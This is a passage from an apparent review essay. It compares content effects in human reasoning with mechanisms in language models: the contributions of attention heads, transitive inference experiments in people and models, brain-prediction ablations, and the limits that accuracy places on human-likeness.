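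|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Unit 3 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Logit difference | +3 | +3 | −3 |

All four units are content-sensitive, because each one's contribution changes when the painting becomes a mountain, but their total depends only on the direction. Zeroing unit 1 leaves a total of −1 for the painting and +1 for the mountain. The network now gets the painting wrong and the mountain right, so the ablation has created a content effect.

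Zhang and McCoy found that the formula fit real models fairly well on simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 60% of the variance in activations at the full stop in Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS 20B. They also gave these models a passive sentence to complete with the subject of the previous sentence, and patched in the activations for a different subject. When they used the formula to calculate the change made by the patch, the effects were almost the same as those of a normal patch, with correlations above 0.999. All the sentences had the same structure, so these results may not extend to ordinary text.

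Content-sensitive heads are therefore compatible with role-filler independence in the model as a whole. The answers of Studdiford and Lupyan's models did vary with the noun, so full independence can't explain their results, but approximate independence could. If the vector for *painting* were $(2, 0.5)$, the logit difference would be 2.5 instead of 3, and the model would assign its answer a slightly lower probability for paintings than for mountains. A slightly imperfect rule could produce errors similar to those produced by a large stock of patterns.

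Fodor and Pylyshyn gave an older reason to doubt that a network's parts can show how people think. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they accepted that a neural network could implement a symbolic system, but argued that its internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology because they would describe only the hardware. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues take an intermediate position in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They think symbolic systems describe the problems minds have to solve, while neural networks are a better guide to how minds approximately solve them, partly because people follow rules imperfectly. Their view is a reason to study attention heads, but it doesn't show that a particular model's heads correspond to anything in people.

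### Prior knowledge against the given facts

People may have both an abstract procedure and learned associations, and content effects may arise when the two disagree. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* using transitive inference, which means working out that A outranks C from knowing that A outranks B and B outranks C.

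They distinguish two strategies. In the *geometric* strategy, the reasoner remembers familiar items as positions along a line and compares those positions in one step. This is how most people know that windmills are larger than toasters. In the *algebraic* strategy, the reasoner works through the given facts one at a time. Greater distance between items makes the geometric strategy easier because their positions are easier to tell apart, but it makes the algebraic strategy harder because linking the items takes more steps, with more chances for error.

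In the first human experiment, 40 people learned an order of seven pictures from feedback on neighbouring pairs. They then answered questions about those pictures with the clues hidden, and about new pictures with the clues shown. Accuracy rose with distance for the familiar pictures, but for the new ones it fell with distance and people took longer.

The second experiment tested how people reason when the stated facts conflict with what they already know. Each question gave eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements matched reality for 49 people and followed a shuffled order, in which a dog might outweigh a horse, for another 50. People in the shuffled group were less accurate, especially when the correct answer contradicted reality. They also became less accurate and slower as distance increased,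 while the other group became more accurate.

This is good evidence that people can use both strategies, but the experiment may underestimate the influence of prior knowledge. Russin and colleagues excluded 18 people who answered at chance. In the shuffled condition, the correct answer agreed with reality exactly half the time, so someone who ignored the statements and relied on real weights would have scored 50%. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the people with the strongest content effects.

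Russin and colleagues also gave 22 language models facts on topics such as the populations of US states, in the true order or reversed. When the models answered immediately, they were more accurate with the true order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Letting them reason first, for up to 1,024 tokens, improved accuracy on the reversed order in 98 of the 110. In Qwen3 32B, questions about items further apart in the order needed more reasoning. Small transformers trained for the task mostly followed the familiar order when they answered reversed problems without reasoning, which put them below chance, but a few reasoning steps were enough for them to recover.

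The two strategies also depended on different parts of the models. Erasing the direction that represents the familiar order made Qwen3 32B worse at questions about that order, but not at problems it could reason through. Ablating 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the given facts during reasoning, had roughly the opposite effect. Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment lacks this double dissociation. In the small transformers, erasing the direction also removed the bias towards the familiar order, which links the content effect more directly to stored knowledge.

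The parallels in people are much coarser. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex couldn't order names from scrambled statements. In another study, with 11 people per drug, a sedative that impairs explicit memory improved performance on new pairs from a learned order. Ablating the fact-reading heads while the small transformers learned an order had a similar effect. These parallels support a broad division between two systems, but they don't show that particular heads match particular brain circuits.

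Russin and colleagues cite Studdiford and Lupyan's findings among the content effects that their framework explains. The framework fits the stove problems well, because people's knowledge that stoves heat food competes with the fact that the stew is on the table. It fits the compass problems less well, because nothing people know about paintings contradicts the statement that one is north of Ali. Why the noun matters there needs further explanation. If the framework is right about the stove problems, people's errors on them come from patterns that win a competition, so the errors aren't evidence that people lack an abstract procedure.

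### Predicting brain activity after ablation

Cui and colleagues connected ablation to people more directly by testing how well an ablated model predicts brain activity in people listening to a story. For each small region of the cortex, they fitted a linear formula to predict activity from the model's final-layer activations, then tested it on recordings they hadn't used for fitting. Removing the parameters important for all three languages made these predictions much worse.

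Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage may explain part of this loss, and their other measurements make that a serious concern. In the intact Qwen2.5 7B, activations for the three languages formed distinct clusters, with a separation score of 0.43 on a scale where 1 means completely separate. After the ablation, the score fell to 0.06. With so little structure left, the activations would probably be poor predictors of almost anything about the story.

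Even an ablation that did no general damage would show only which parts of the model the prediction depends on. A model and a brain may respond to the same features of a story but process them differently. Cui and colleagues say that their results don't imply that the cortex runs the same algorithm as a transformer. The same limit applies to Studdiford and Lupyan's measure of fit, which compares answers instead of brain activity.

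### Why more accurate models resemble people less

People averaged 71% on Studdiford and Lupyan's main test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but both were less like people than Gemma 4 12B, which had the best fit and scored only 61%. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Studdiford and Lupyan had only right-or-wrong answers from the most accurate models, and a model that rarely errs has few errors to compare with human ones. If human accuracy across items follows a normal curve, the largest share of its variance that such answers can explain is

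$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\phi(z_p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $\phi(z_p)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the point with a share $p$ of the curve below it. At 61% accuracy the limit is about 62%. At 90% it is about 34%, even if the model fails on exactly the items that people find hardest. Real human scores can't exceed 100%, so these limits are approximate, but they show that some loss of resemblance is unavoidable.

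Another cause may be that DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering. Russin and colleagues' results suggest that this weakens the influence of prior knowledge. The model still resembled people in that it tended to reason for longer on problems that people got wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan call the length of its reasoning a better predictor of human accuracy than another model's logit difference, but their own regression suggests the opposite, with a *t*-statistic of 7.0 for the logit difference and 3.3 for length.

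They doubt that the accurate models succeed because of more abstract representations. They think these models may have learned to form abstractions that suit the task, but this is speculation, because they didn't examine these models' internals. All the content-sensitive mechanisms they examined are in models that make many mistakes.

Accuracy is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a model to stand in for people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A model that solved every compass problem would meet that standard but would be a worse model of the people in this study. Choosing the model that best fits people's responses also has a drawback, since it may match them through a different process and fail on problems that people solve.

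Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing response times, uncertainty and explanations as well as accuracy and errors. Studdiford and Lupyan recorded reading and response times and collected written justifications, so they could test their models against these as well as the pattern of errors. Firestone also suggests giving machines human-like constraints, which for accurate reasoning models could mean limiting how long they reason. If their errors then resembled human ones, the original difference would be at least partly one of performance.

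Experiments on people would test the third step more directly. Participants could answer the compass problems under time pressure, or with plenty of time and a reward for accuracy. If the difference between paintings and mountains disappeared in the second condition, people would seem to have an abstract rule that they often don't use. If it stayed the same size, the case for pattern matching would be much stronger.
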